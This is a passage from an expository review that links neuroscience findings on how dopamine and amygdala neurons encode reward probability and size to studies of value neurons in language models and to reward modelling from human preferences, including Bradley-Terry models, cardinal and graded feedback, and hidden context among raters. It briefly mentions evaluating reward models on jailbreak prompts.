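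Grabenhorst and colleagues suggest that amygdala neurons combine probability and size mainly when the animal has to make a decision. That may be right, but the timing of the cues could also explain the result, because the choice task showed both attributes of an option at once and the other task showed them one after the other. A task with simultaneous cues and no choice would separate the two explanations.

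The choice task is also relevant to Morén and Balkenius's model, in which the size unit is named after the amygdala and never unlearns. Amygdala activity in these monkeys followed a learned probability that rose and fell within a session. A unit that never unlearns could not produce this pattern by itself, although the amygdala might receive the updated probability from elsewhere.

### Dopamine neurons merge the two

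Temporal-difference learning predicts that the error signal at a cue combines reward size and probability. If an animal expects nothing and then sees a cue for a reward of size m with probability p, its prediction error is pm. If the reward arrives, the error is m − pm, or m(1 − p). A gamble of size 1 at probability 0.5 and a sure reward of size 0.5 therefore produce the same error of 0.5 at the cue. They differ only at the outcome, where the gamble produces an error of +0.5 or −0.5 and the sure reward produces none.

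Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Wolfram Schultz tested the probability half of this prediction in 2003. The more likely a picture made a drop of juice, the more strongly dopamine neurons responded to the picture and the less strongly they responded to the juice. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* (Lak, Stauffer and Schultz, 2016) built on this relationship between cue responses and probability. The 2003 study also found that firing rose slowly between the picture and the time of the reward, most steeply when the probability was 0.5. Fiorillo and colleagues interpreted this rise as a separate signal of uncertainty. Yael Niv and colleagues objected that it could be a by-product of averaging ordinary prediction errors over trials. While an animal is learning, these errors move backwards from the reward to the cue over successive trials. Dopamine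 neurons have a low baseline firing rate, and their firing can't fall far below it, so the negative errors would fail to cancel the positive ones in the average.

In 2005 Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz varied the size of the reward. Each picture signalled two possible amounts of juice with equal probability. A drop of 0.15 ml raised dopamine firing when the alternative was 0.05 ml and lowered it when the alternative was 0.5 ml, as a prediction error should. The responses also adjusted to the range, so the larger of two amounts produced about the same response whether the two were close together or far apart.

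This rescaling affects what another brain area could learn from the signal. Suppose it were complete, so that neurons reported each error divided by the standard deviation of the reward. For an option that pays m with probability p and otherwise nothing, the response to a reward would be

(m − pm) / (m√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p)

With this rescaling, a win on an even gamble would give a response of 1 whether the reward was 0.1 ml or 10 ml, so a learner that received only this number could not tell how large the reward was. Real dopamine neurons do respond more to cues for larger rewards, so the rescaling can't remove size everywhere. Even so, the strength of a dopamine response does not directly indicate the reward's volume.

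The dopamine response does not translate directly into expected millilitres of juice either. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, used two monkeys' choices under risk to measure how much different amounts of juice were worth to them, which economists call *utility*. Utility usually follows a curve, so an extra drop is worth more at some amounts than at others. The review *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* reports that the same unexpected surplus of juice excited dopamine neurons more where this curve was steep than where it was flat. Schultz's web page *dopamine subjective value* describes a test similar to comparing a gamble with a sure reward. When a monkey was indifferent between the two options, its dopamine neurons responded equally to both, even if the average amounts of juice differed.

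Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2026), in *Full dopamine coding of basic economic subjective value*, add that probability enters the signal in a subjective form as well. In many economic models the value of a gamble is

w(p) × u(m)

where u(m) is the utility of the reward and w(p) is the weight that the decision maker gives to its probability. If an animal treated a 25% chance as though it were 35%, for example, the cue response to that gamble would be the same as to a sure reward with 35% of the utility. In monkeys, the combined response of many dopamine neurons matched this product and fitted the choices of the individual animal. Animals may differ in w. Of the two monkeys in the study of the continuity axiom, one made choices that a curved w described clearly better than a straight line, while for the other it made almost no difference.

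### Monkeys that bid for juice

Researchers usually estimate utility by averaging over many choices, but how much a monkey wants the same juice may change from moment to moment. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) measured how much two monkeys wanted juice on each trial by having them bid for it.

On each trial the monkey saw a picture that stood for one of three amounts of juice. It had a budget of 1.2 ml of water and moved a lever to bid part of it. A computer then made a random bid. If the monkey's bid was at least as high, it got the juice and gave up water equal to the computer's bid. Otherwise it got no juice and kept all the water.

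Under these rules, the monkey does best by bidding what the juice is worth to it, because a higher bid risks giving up too much water and a lower bid risks missing a good trade. Suppose the juice is worth 0.6 ml of water. If the monkey bids 0.9 and the computer bids 0.8, the monkey gives up 0.8 ml of water for juice worth 0.6. If it bids 0.3 and the computer bids 0.4, it misses the chance to get the juice for 0.4 ml.

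The researchers identified 268 probable dopamine neurons. In 73 of them, the response to the picture correlated with the bid that followed. These 73 neurons responded more strongly to the same picture on trials when the monkey went on to bid more, although for one monkey this difference was not statistically significant at the largest amount. Their responses did not differ significantly when the monkey made similar bids for different amounts. About 20 such neurons were enough to predict roughly 60% of the variation in bids.

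This is good evidence that dopamine responses follow an animal's momentary valuation more closely than the physical amount. But it does not isolate outcome value, because a higher bid also wins more often. If the computer's bids are spread evenly from 0 to 1.2 ml, a bid of 0.6 ml wins half the time and a bid of 0.9 ml wins three quarters of the time. A monkey that is about to bid high therefore wants the juice more and can also expect a better chance of getting it. Hill and colleagues cued the amount of juice but not the chance of getting it, so the responses could reflect value, probability or both.

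The cue response of dopamine neurons thus resembles the estimate of a single-number learner, except that it reflects utility instead of amount and weighted probability instead of probability. Putting all options on one scale makes it easier to choose between them, but the signal has the same weakness as that learner when something changes. The differences between individual dopamine neurons may carry more information. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* used these differences to reconstruct likely reward sizes and times.

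### When people estimate a probability

Context affects people's estimates of probability. Lin, Gardner and Wu (2020), in *Context effects on probability estimation*, asked 34 people in a brain scanner to estimate how often abstract images led to a reward. Each block of trials included two images. People gave a higher estimate for an image with a 50% chance of reward when the other image had a 10% chance than when it had a 90% chance, and 27 of the 34 showed this pattern. The two 50% images had led to a reward equally often, so a difference in reward frequency doesn't explain the effect. When people later chose between these two images, they tended to prefer the one they had seen with the 10% image.

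The effect was clear only at 50%. Lin and colleagues suggest that context matters more when the outcome is more uncertain. The dopamine neurons' response to the 0.15 ml drop also depended on the alternative, but here the alternative shifted a probability.

Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low at the front of the brain that many studies link to value, predicted how strongly context affected a person's estimates. So did activity in two areas that other studies link to uncertainty. The researchers conclude that valuation and probability estimation both use the first area and that the other two contribute something specific to probability. The first conclusion is hard to assess because the images differed in their chance of reward but not in the size of the reward. An image with a higher estimated probability was therefore also worth more, and the first area might have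 been responding to that higher value.

### The timing of surprise in the human brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp. It locates brain activity poorly but times it to within milliseconds, so it can show whether the brain responds to different properties of an outcome at different moments. *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing* (Hoy, Steiner and Knight, 2021) uses EEG to examine a long dispute about one early response.

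Roughly 200 to 250 milliseconds after people learn the outcome, the voltage over the front of the head dips, usually further after a loss than after a win. According to one influential theory, the dip reflects a *signed* prediction error that originates in dopamine neurons, so it should deepen the further an outcome falls short of expectation. In a rival theory, the dip reflects an *unsigned* error, |δ|, which measures how surprising the outcome is, whether good or bad. According to a third view, the dip reflects only whether the outcome was good or bad, and a later response reflects how surprising it was.

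Hoy and colleagues tested 32 young adults. Lights started to move around a circle, and people had to press a button one second later, when the lights would have completed the circle. The computer adjusted the permitted timing error so that people won about 83% of the time in easy blocks and 18% in hard ones. A win added 100 points and a loss subtracted 100. On a random 12% of trials, people got neutral feedback and their score did not change.

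If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and neutral feedback as 0, the expected value is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, leaving aside the neutral trials. That is about 0.65 in the easy blocks and −0.64 in the hard ones. Subtracting it from each outcome gives these average prediction errors:

| Outcome | Easy block | Hard block |
|---|---|---|
| Win | +0.35 | +1.64 |
| Neutral | −0.65 | +0.64 |
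| Loss | −1.65 | −0.36 |

The same neutral feedback is a disappointment in an easy block and a relief in a hard one. Wins and losses could each be expected or surprising, so the researchers could separate whether an outcome was good or bad from whether it was surprising. Every win was worth the same number of points, so the task did not vary reward size in the usual sense. The paper uses "RPE magnitude" to mean the unsigned prediction error.

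When the researchers analysed wins and losses together, the effect of the signed error on the voltage peaked at the front of the head after 216 milliseconds. The effect of the unsigned error peaked towards the back after 308 milliseconds, and the effect of the outcome's probability peaked at the front after 380. Models that included people's expectations predicted the voltages better than models that used only the outcomes. These results seemed to support the dopamine theory of the early dip, combined with a separate later response to surprise.

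Then they analysed good and bad outcomes separately and found that the early signed effect had two sources. After bad outcomes, a larger surprise made the voltage at the front of the head more negative at 216 milliseconds. After good outcomes, a larger surprise made the voltage more positive, mostly towards the back, peaking at about 312 milliseconds. The two responses overlap in time.

This overlap can look like a signed error. Suppose one process lowers the voltage by |δ| after bad outcomes and another raises it by |δ| after good ones. A bad outcome with δ = −1.65 changes the voltage by −1.65, and a good one with δ = +1.64 changes it by +1.64. The voltage change equals δ on every trial, although neither process computes a signed error.

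The response to bad outcomes was also strongest at 4 to 8 cycles per second, while the response to good outcomes was strongest at 1 to 4, so they are unlikely to be two halves of one response. Hoy and colleagues conclude that the frontal dip is part of a general signal that behaviour needs to change. In their task, people had reason to adjust after a loss but little reason to after a win. Other experiments have found the dip after surprising wins that meant the rules might have changed, which the dopamine theory doesn't predict.

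This is strong evidence against treating the early dip as a signed prediction error. It is weaker evidence that the brain lacks such errors at this stage, because if one process responds to disappointments and another to pleasant surprises, the brain must already have distinguished the two, and the two processes together still encode the error's sign.

The late effect of probability had the same direction after good and bad outcomes and appeared in both groups in the sample. It is the closest this experiment came to finding a response to probability alone. Neutral feedback, which was rare in both kinds of block, came with an unusual sound, so the effect could partly be a reaction to novelty. But 22 of the participants also did a task with rare, novel sounds, and their responses in that task did not correlate with the late effect. The researchers want to see the late effect replicated in other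 tasks.

### "Value neurons" in language models

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), by Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, uses neuroscience terms for parts of a language model. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, and the paper calls each position in this list a neuron. It reports a small set of *value neurons* that predict how well the model will do and a small set of *dopamine neurons* that track changes in that prediction.

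The search for value neurons used a *probe*, a small separate network that reads the language model's hidden state and outputs one number. The language model worked through problems and received a reward only when its answer was complete, 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The probe was trained to predict this reward with temporal-difference learning.

The researchers then removed the probe's inputs in stages, starting with those it weighted least. On mathematics problems, the probe predicted success about as well with less than 1% of the inputs as with all of them. The remaining inputs are the value neurons.

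Predictions from the value neurons were moderately accurate. Before the models began answering, these predictions ranked a random solved problem above a random unsolved one 67% of the time on average across four models, compared with 50% for guessing. Question length alone gave 62% and was the better predictor for one model. The comparison somewhat favours the value neurons because the researchers used the number of neurons that gave the best result. At the end of the answer, accuracy was mostly above 80%.

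To see whether the model used these neurons, the researchers set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. The model normally solved 75.2% of problems from a mathematics benchmark. The table shows the percentage it solved after this change, and after zeroing 1% of neurons chosen at random, by a probe trained to predict the next word, or by Wanda, a standard method for finding the parts of a network that matter most.

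| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-word probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |

The model's performance clearly depends on the value neurons, but it is less clear that this is because they carry value. A model that had lost only its estimate of its own chances might be expected to manage its effort badly, but not to fail almost every problem, as this model did after the change to layer 5. Xu and colleagues note that the chosen neurons may overlap with positions where the model's activity is unusually large, and that another round of training might select different ones. To address the concern about general damage, they show that zeroing value neurons in layer 2 hardly affected two tests of factual recall, while accuracy on three reasoning tests fell by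 16 to 40 percentage points. But moderate general damage could produce the same pattern, because a factual answer takes a few words while a mathematical solution takes many steps, each of which can go wrong.

### "Dopamine neurons" in language models

To find the dopamine neurons, the researchers divided each answer into paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model finish the answer several times and counted how often it was right. If 3 of 10 attempts succeeded before a paragraph and 8 of 10 succeeded after it, the paragraph's prediction error was 0.5, without discounting. They trained a second probe to predict these errors from the hidden state, using only paragraphs with an error larger than 0.3 in either direction. A small share of the neurons was again enough to predict the errors. The activation of one of these neurons peaked when the model found a decisive step and dipped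 when it made a mistake.

The researchers also had the model write four versions of each paragraph and keep the one the second probe scored highest. Across three models, this raised average accuracy on the mathematics benchmark to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking a version at random.

The comparison with dopamine doesn't extend to learning. In the theory behind the name, dopamine carries an error that changes later predictions. These language models were not learning while they answered, so the experiments can't show that the signal causes any learning.

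Like the experiments in which monkeys always received the same drop of juice, the experiments on "value neurons" cannot separate value from probability. The final reward was always 1 or 0, so the value of a half-finished answer was its probability of success. The researchers tested several kinds of task, including coding, but did not vary the size of the reward. Their value neurons could equally be probability neurons, and their dopamine neurons could track changes in that probability. The researchers use the value neurons to measure the model's confidence, which fits this reading well. Value neurons from different datasets also overlapped more than chance would predict, but neurons encoding a general estimate of difficulty would overlap in the same way.

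An experiment could test whether a neuron encodes value or probability by making some problems worth more than others. A problem worth 1 point with an 80% chance of success and a problem worth 2 points with a 40% chance both have an expected value of 0.8. A value neuron should respond equally to them, while a probability neuron should respond more to the first. A model whose training never involved different amounts of reward may have no value neurons.

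### Probes for utility

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of outcomes described in words, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. From the answers, they estimated the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. They then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the hidden state's activations, to predict the mean and variance from the description of a single outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted preferences nearly as well as the estimated utilities did.

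The descriptions present each outcome as a fact, so its probability is always 1. The probes therefore track outcome value more closely than Xu and colleagues' value neurons do, but they don't show how a model represents an uncertain outcome.

Mazeika and colleagues studied gambles through the models' stated preferences, not with the probes. If a model weights the value of each outcome by its probability, its utility for "a 50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" should lie halfway between its utilities for the two amounts. Larger models came closer to this rule, including when they had to supply the probabilities themselves, as with an election that any of several candidates could win. These models therefore act somewhat as if they weight values by probabilities, but their answers don't show whether they represent the two separately. A first test would be to apply the probes to descriptions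 of gambles that keep the outcome fixed and vary its probability.

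## What reward models learn from human preferences

Most reward models learn from comparisons in which raters record which answer they prefer, but usually not by how much. The standard method therefore estimates *preference strength*, meaning how much better one answer is than the other, from how often people choose each answer.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard method uses a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater chooses A is

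P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Solving for the rewards gives

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

The fraction P/(1 − P) is the odds of choosing A, so the gap between the two rewards is the log-odds. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps between rewards affect these probabilities, so adding 10 to every reward would leave them the same.

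In a hypothetical pair of answers, the only difference is that one fixes a spelling mistake, and 99% of raters choose it. In a second pair, one answer corrects dangerous medical advice, but only 70% choose it because the dangerous version sounds more confident. The reward gap is ln(99/1), or about 4.6, for the spelling fix and ln(70/30), or about 0.85, for the medical correction. The spelling fix gets the larger gap because raters chose it more often, even though the medical correction is more important.

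The size of the gap affects what a chatbot learns. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train the chatbot to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, with the penalty's strength set by a coefficient β. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard solution, in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer with reward r is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β). Suppose β is 1 and the original model was equally likely to give either answer in each pair. The trained model will then spell correctly 99% of the time and give the safe advice 70% of the time, exactly as often as the raters chose those answers. If β is 0.1, the odds of safe advice rise to about 4,800 to 1. With a weak penalty, the problem can therefore go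 unnoticed as long as the chatbot can improve both answers at once.

### When choices can reveal strength

The best defence of the method is that the noise in people's choices carries information. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out the assumptions: each answer has a fixed true score, and each rater misjudges it by some random amount. If the difference between a rater's errors on two answers has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the Bradley-Terry formula follows. A score gap of 0.1 then produces a 52.5% majority and a gap of 1 a 73% majority, so many choices can reveal a difference that no single rater could measure.

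Some direct evidence suggests that people choose an answer more often when they prefer it more strongly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared the same two answers in two sessions. If they called one answer "much better" in the first session, they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% if they called it "slightly better". However, the study included only 75 repeated comparisons.

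Large reward gaps are harder to measure. A gap of 5 gives a 99.3% majority and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%, a difference too small to detect with any realistic number of raters. Small errors in the frequency also matter more near the extremes. Going from 50% to 51% changes the gap by 0.04, but 98% to 99% changes it by 0.7. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers of similar quality. Large gaps can then be estimated by adding smaller ones. If A beats B and B beats C, each 88% of the time, both gaps are about 2, so the gap between A and C is about 4.

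On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model has a long record. In a typical training set for a reward model, each answer appears in only one comparison, so the network has to estimate how often people would prefer one answer to another by pooling answers that it represents in similar ways. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward varies smoothly enough, the learned differences in reward between answers approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows.

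The proof depends on the noise assumption, which is doubtful in the example above because almost anyone can spot a spelling mistake, while medical advice is hard to judge. Choice frequency measures the gap between two responses relative to the noise, so a trivial difference that is easy to see can get a larger reward gap than a vital one that is easy to miss.

Another defence is that a reward model doesn't always need to measure how strong a preference is. If a program generates several answers to one question and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model therefore needs to be right only up to a *monotonic transformation*, a change to the scores that keeps their order. An ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer would win its comparison can then serve as the reward model too, and they report that this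 works across more than 12,000 training runs.

When outcomes are uncertain, choosing an action requires knowing how strongly the outcomes are preferred as well as their order. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of a risky action that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic, and a safe action that is always mediocre. Suppose the risky action succeeds 90% of the time, a good result is worth 10 and a mediocre one 8. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the risky action has an expected value of 9 and is the better choice. If a catastrophe is worth −100, the risky action's expected value is −1 and the safe action is better. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases, so an agent that knows only the order and the probabilities can't tell which action to choose.

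### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Preference rankings can also be insufficient when outcomes are certain, because training a language model involves trade-offs between prompts. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) followed 100 test examples during one training run and found that 27% had worse results at the end than at the start, even though the overall result improved.

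Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that learns only from the order of answers can always pick the model its developer would most prefer. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a style prompt. Two developers agree on the better answer to each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other more about style. Their comparisons are identical, so any such method must pick the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model. The proof assumes the comparisons contain no errors, so it does not rule out using noisy choices to infer how strongly people prefer an answer from how often they choose it. Whitfill and Slocum object that fixing an obvious spelling error and fixing dangerous medical advice could both win nearly 100% of the time, and that with only one comparison per pair, no one can observe how often each answer wins.

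The researchers' remedy is *cardinal* feedback, which measures how much better one answer is than another. Five labellers stated what they would pay to replace one answer with the other, across more than 25,000 pairs. Each judgment took an estimated 6–10% longer than simply choosing the better answer. In one pair, a full answer about data structures was valued 6.34 higher than a spreadsheet error message, after the researchers adjusted for differences between labellers. In another, two adequate explanations of "nuclear family" differed by 0.13.

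The reward model is then trained to minimize the squared error between its reward gaps and the payments, so it learns the average payment. In the invented example, suppose the 70% who choose the medical correction would pay $10 for it, and the 30% who choose the other answer would pay $1 to avoid it. The average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = $6.70. If everyone would pay 10 cents for their preferred spelling, the average for the spelling fix is just under 10 cents. The model now correctly ranks the medical correction as more important than the spelling fix, provided that at least some labellers notice the danger.

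Whitfill and Slocum tested the idea in several ways. In one test, they compared *direct preference optimization*, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula without training a separate reward model, with a version that uses the payments.

In the most direct test, two language models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 trials, the method that used payments to measure preference strength favoured the preferred model 90.27% of the time, compared with 83.29% for the method that used choices alone. The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials. In those, the method with payments was right 91.67% of the time and the method with choices alone 33.33% (both could be right if the labeller was indifferent).

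On held-out data, the version trained on payments also predicted payments with 55.92% less squared error. This result is less informative than it looks because a model trained on payments learns their units as well as their relative sizes, whereas Bradley-Terry rewards are in log-odds.

In a simulation that took its preferences from an existing reward model, the payment method achieved 50% more reward on average than the Bradley-Terry method. But the simulated labels had no noise, and the Bradley-Terry method needs noise to learn how strong preferences are, so the simulation was close to a worst case for Bradley-Terry.

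The last test trained a full chatbot on the real payments:

| Measure | Choices only | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As predicted, the payments made the model do better on the pairs that people cared about and worse on style. But both models were close to chance on most of these measures, and both lost to GPT-4 nearly every time. There is good evidence that preference strength matters for choosing between models, but still little evidence that collecting it produces much better chatbots.

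### Grading the comparisons

A less demanding option is to let raters choose between grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Companies already collect such grades but don't always use them. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades, then merged the top two and discarded the rest.

A grade's meaning depends on the instructions raters receive. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. This gives each grade a clear number and wastes less data, but the grades then measure how many people would prefer an answer instead of how much better it is. Under these instructions, a rater who recognized the dangerous medical advice and expected about 70% of people to recognize it too should call the correction "slightly better".

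Other methods treat the grade as a measure of preference strength. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes two earlier approaches in which the designer chooses numbers by hand. The Llama 2 team required a larger reward gap for stronger grades, with margins such as 3, 2, 1 and 0. The HelpSteer2 team instead multiplied the training loss by up to 3 for strong preferences.

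Afsharrad and colleagues learn the numbers from the data. Their model places thresholds along the scale of reward gaps, and each grade covers the interval between two thresholds. If raters' judgments have logistic noise around the true gap s, the probability of a grade between thresholds a and b is

σ(b − s) − σ(a − s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Suppose "slightly better" covers perceived gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, "better" covers 1.5 to 3, and "significantly better" covers anything above 3. For a true gap of 1, raters will say "slightly better" 24% of the time, "better" 26% and "significantly better" 12%. The other 38% of the time, they will call the answers equal or prefer the other one. Training finds the rewards and thresholds that make the observed grades most likely.

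On 448 held-out comparisons with seven possible grades, this method predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds to finished reward models trained with the older methods achieved at best 16.1% and 48.7%. The reward model therefore has to learn preference strength during training, because that information is largely missing afterwards.

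The method also made 282 ranking errors on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 433 for plain Bradley-Terry. The average reward gap in those errors fell from 3.827 to 0.501. Afsharrad and colleagues take this to mean that the remaining mistakes are mild. But some of the drop may only reflect a change of scale, because their training penalizes large thresholds and so keeps all the rewards small, while nothing comparable limits the plain model's rewards.

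The new method's advantage over older ways of using grades is less clear. Its best version had the highest average in 7 of 12 comparisons across two benchmarks. Those benchmarks test only which answer scores higher, so they can't show whether a model has learned preference strength correctly.

### Inferring strength from other signals

Kaufmann and colleagues looked for signs of preference strength that don't require asking raters an extra question. For example, people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. But some people are generally faster than others, so absolute response times are a poor measure of strength. ResponseRank therefore compares signals only within a group, such as one rater's choices, and uses only their order.

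Suppose one rater made two choices, the first faster than the second. If the reward model gives the chosen answers leads of s₁ and s₂, ResponseRank assigns this ordering the probability

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The 1 in each denominator is e⁰, which stands for an imaginary tie. A lead of 2 for the faster choice and 1 for the slower one gives a probability of 0.49, while swapping the leads gives 0.22, so training favours a larger lead for the faster choice. With a single comparison in the group, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula.

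In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of Bradley-Terry with 61–83% of the data. The real data came from 227 crowdworkers, with four judgments of each comparison. Response times did not help, perhaps because the raters also had to fill in grades and explanations. Using the raters' own grades improved the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four raters improved it by 3.0 points, and the model matched Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer comparisons.

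However, agreement measures only how often raters choose a response. The most successful signal in this study would still rank a spelling fix that everyone notices above a medical correction that one rater in four misses. The result shows that training on one choice at a time wastes information about how often raters prefer a response, but it provides little evidence about how important the difference is.

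### Three kinds of uncertainty

Reward modelling involves three easily confused kinds of uncertainty, only one of which is outcome probability. A 70% majority, for example, can be mistaken for the probability of an outcome.

| Uncertainty | Example | Would more comparisons remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among raters | Half the raters prefer short answers and half prefer long ones | No |
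| The reward model's ignorance | The training data contained few medical questions | Yes |
| Chance in what the answer leads to | The treatment it recommends works for 60% of patients | No |

Raters may take the 60% into account when they choose, but their choice combines a possibly mistaken forecast with how much they value a cure, and the reward model doesn't receive the two separately.

Researchers call a model's ignorance *epistemic* uncertainty and the randomness that remains even with unlimited data *aleatoric* uncertainty. In reward modelling, *aleatoric* usually refers to uncertainty in the raters' judgments. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), for example, uses it for ambiguity in human data. A reader who expects the term to refer to chance in outcomes may mistakenly conclude that the reward model has learned the probability of an outcome.

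Researchers can separate a reward model's ignorance from disagreement among raters by training several models on the same task. *AERO* (2026), a method for deciding which comparisons to send to raters, uses a standard calculation that subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. Suppose one model predicts that 90% of raters will choose A and another predicts 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, measures the models' ignorance. If both models predict 50%, the difference is zero because they agree that raters are evenly split, and asking more raters would improve the models little.

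*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the reward model's ignorance by the spread among several networks and human disagreement by the spread among ratings, and reduces the reward for an action as either spread grows. This assumes that the reward can't be far wrong when both spreads are small. Dangerous advice that sounds convincing to every rater would violate that assumption.

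### When raters want different things

Besides adding noise, disagreement among raters can produce preferences that no set of rewards fits. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three answers in which two thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. This can happen even if each rater is consistent. Under Bradley-Terry, each two-thirds preference implies a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps would add up to about 2.08, but the gaps between fixed scores around a cycle must add up to zero.

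A reward model may favour the wrong answer even when the preferences aren't circular. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to the 80% of users with high incomes, with a value of −1, and has a value of 10 for the other 20%. (These values are invented.) Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of users choose the answer without it, so the reward for the answer with it is lower by about 1.4 (ln(20/80) ≈ −1.4).

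A user's income here is *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. This ranking usually matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but otherwise it may not. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

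One test case closely resembles a choice between a gamble and a sure reward. Options have labels a from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option is always worth a. From 0.8 upward, it is worth either 2a or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss that applies to all options at once. Every option has an average value of a, so 0.9 should rank above 0.7. But ordinary preference learning closely follows the Borda count, which is the average share of options that an option beats, with ties counted as half. Option 0.9 beats 90% of the options when it is worth 2a. When it is worth nothing, it beats none and ties with the 20% that are also worth nothing. Its Borda count is therefore 0.5, compared with 0.8 for option 0.7, so preference learning ranks the gamble lower despite its higher average value.

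### Learning a distribution for each answer

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible rewards for each answer. (Distributional reinforcement learning does something similar for rewards that an agent receives.) One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. The probability that raters prefer A to B is then

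Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The other version learns a histogram over a fixed list of rewards. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of such models, under particular assumptions about the distributions.

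Letting the spread vary removes the assumption that all judgments are equally noisy. In the invented example, a 99% majority requires a mean gap of 2.33 times the combined spread (the square root in the formula), and a 70% majority requires 0.52 times. If the spread is 0.1 for the spelling fix and 10 for the medical correction, the gaps are 0.23 and 5.2, so the medical correction matters more, as it should. But a comparison between two answers determines only the ratio of gap to spread. The model must estimate the spread from how the same or similar answers fare against others, and even then the impossibility result applies.

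Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The data given to the reward model did not indicate which standard each rater had applied. To measure hidden context, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in reward that lies between answers rather than within them, with a lower share indicating more hidden context. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined. The histogram version showed the same pattern. The method therefore detected that the raters were applying different standards.

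The researchers then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The histogram version did worse, at 32.1%, when they used its average reward. When they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, the figure fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. This method gives helpful but harmful answers a low score because their distributions include low rewards for harm as well as high rewards for helpfulness.

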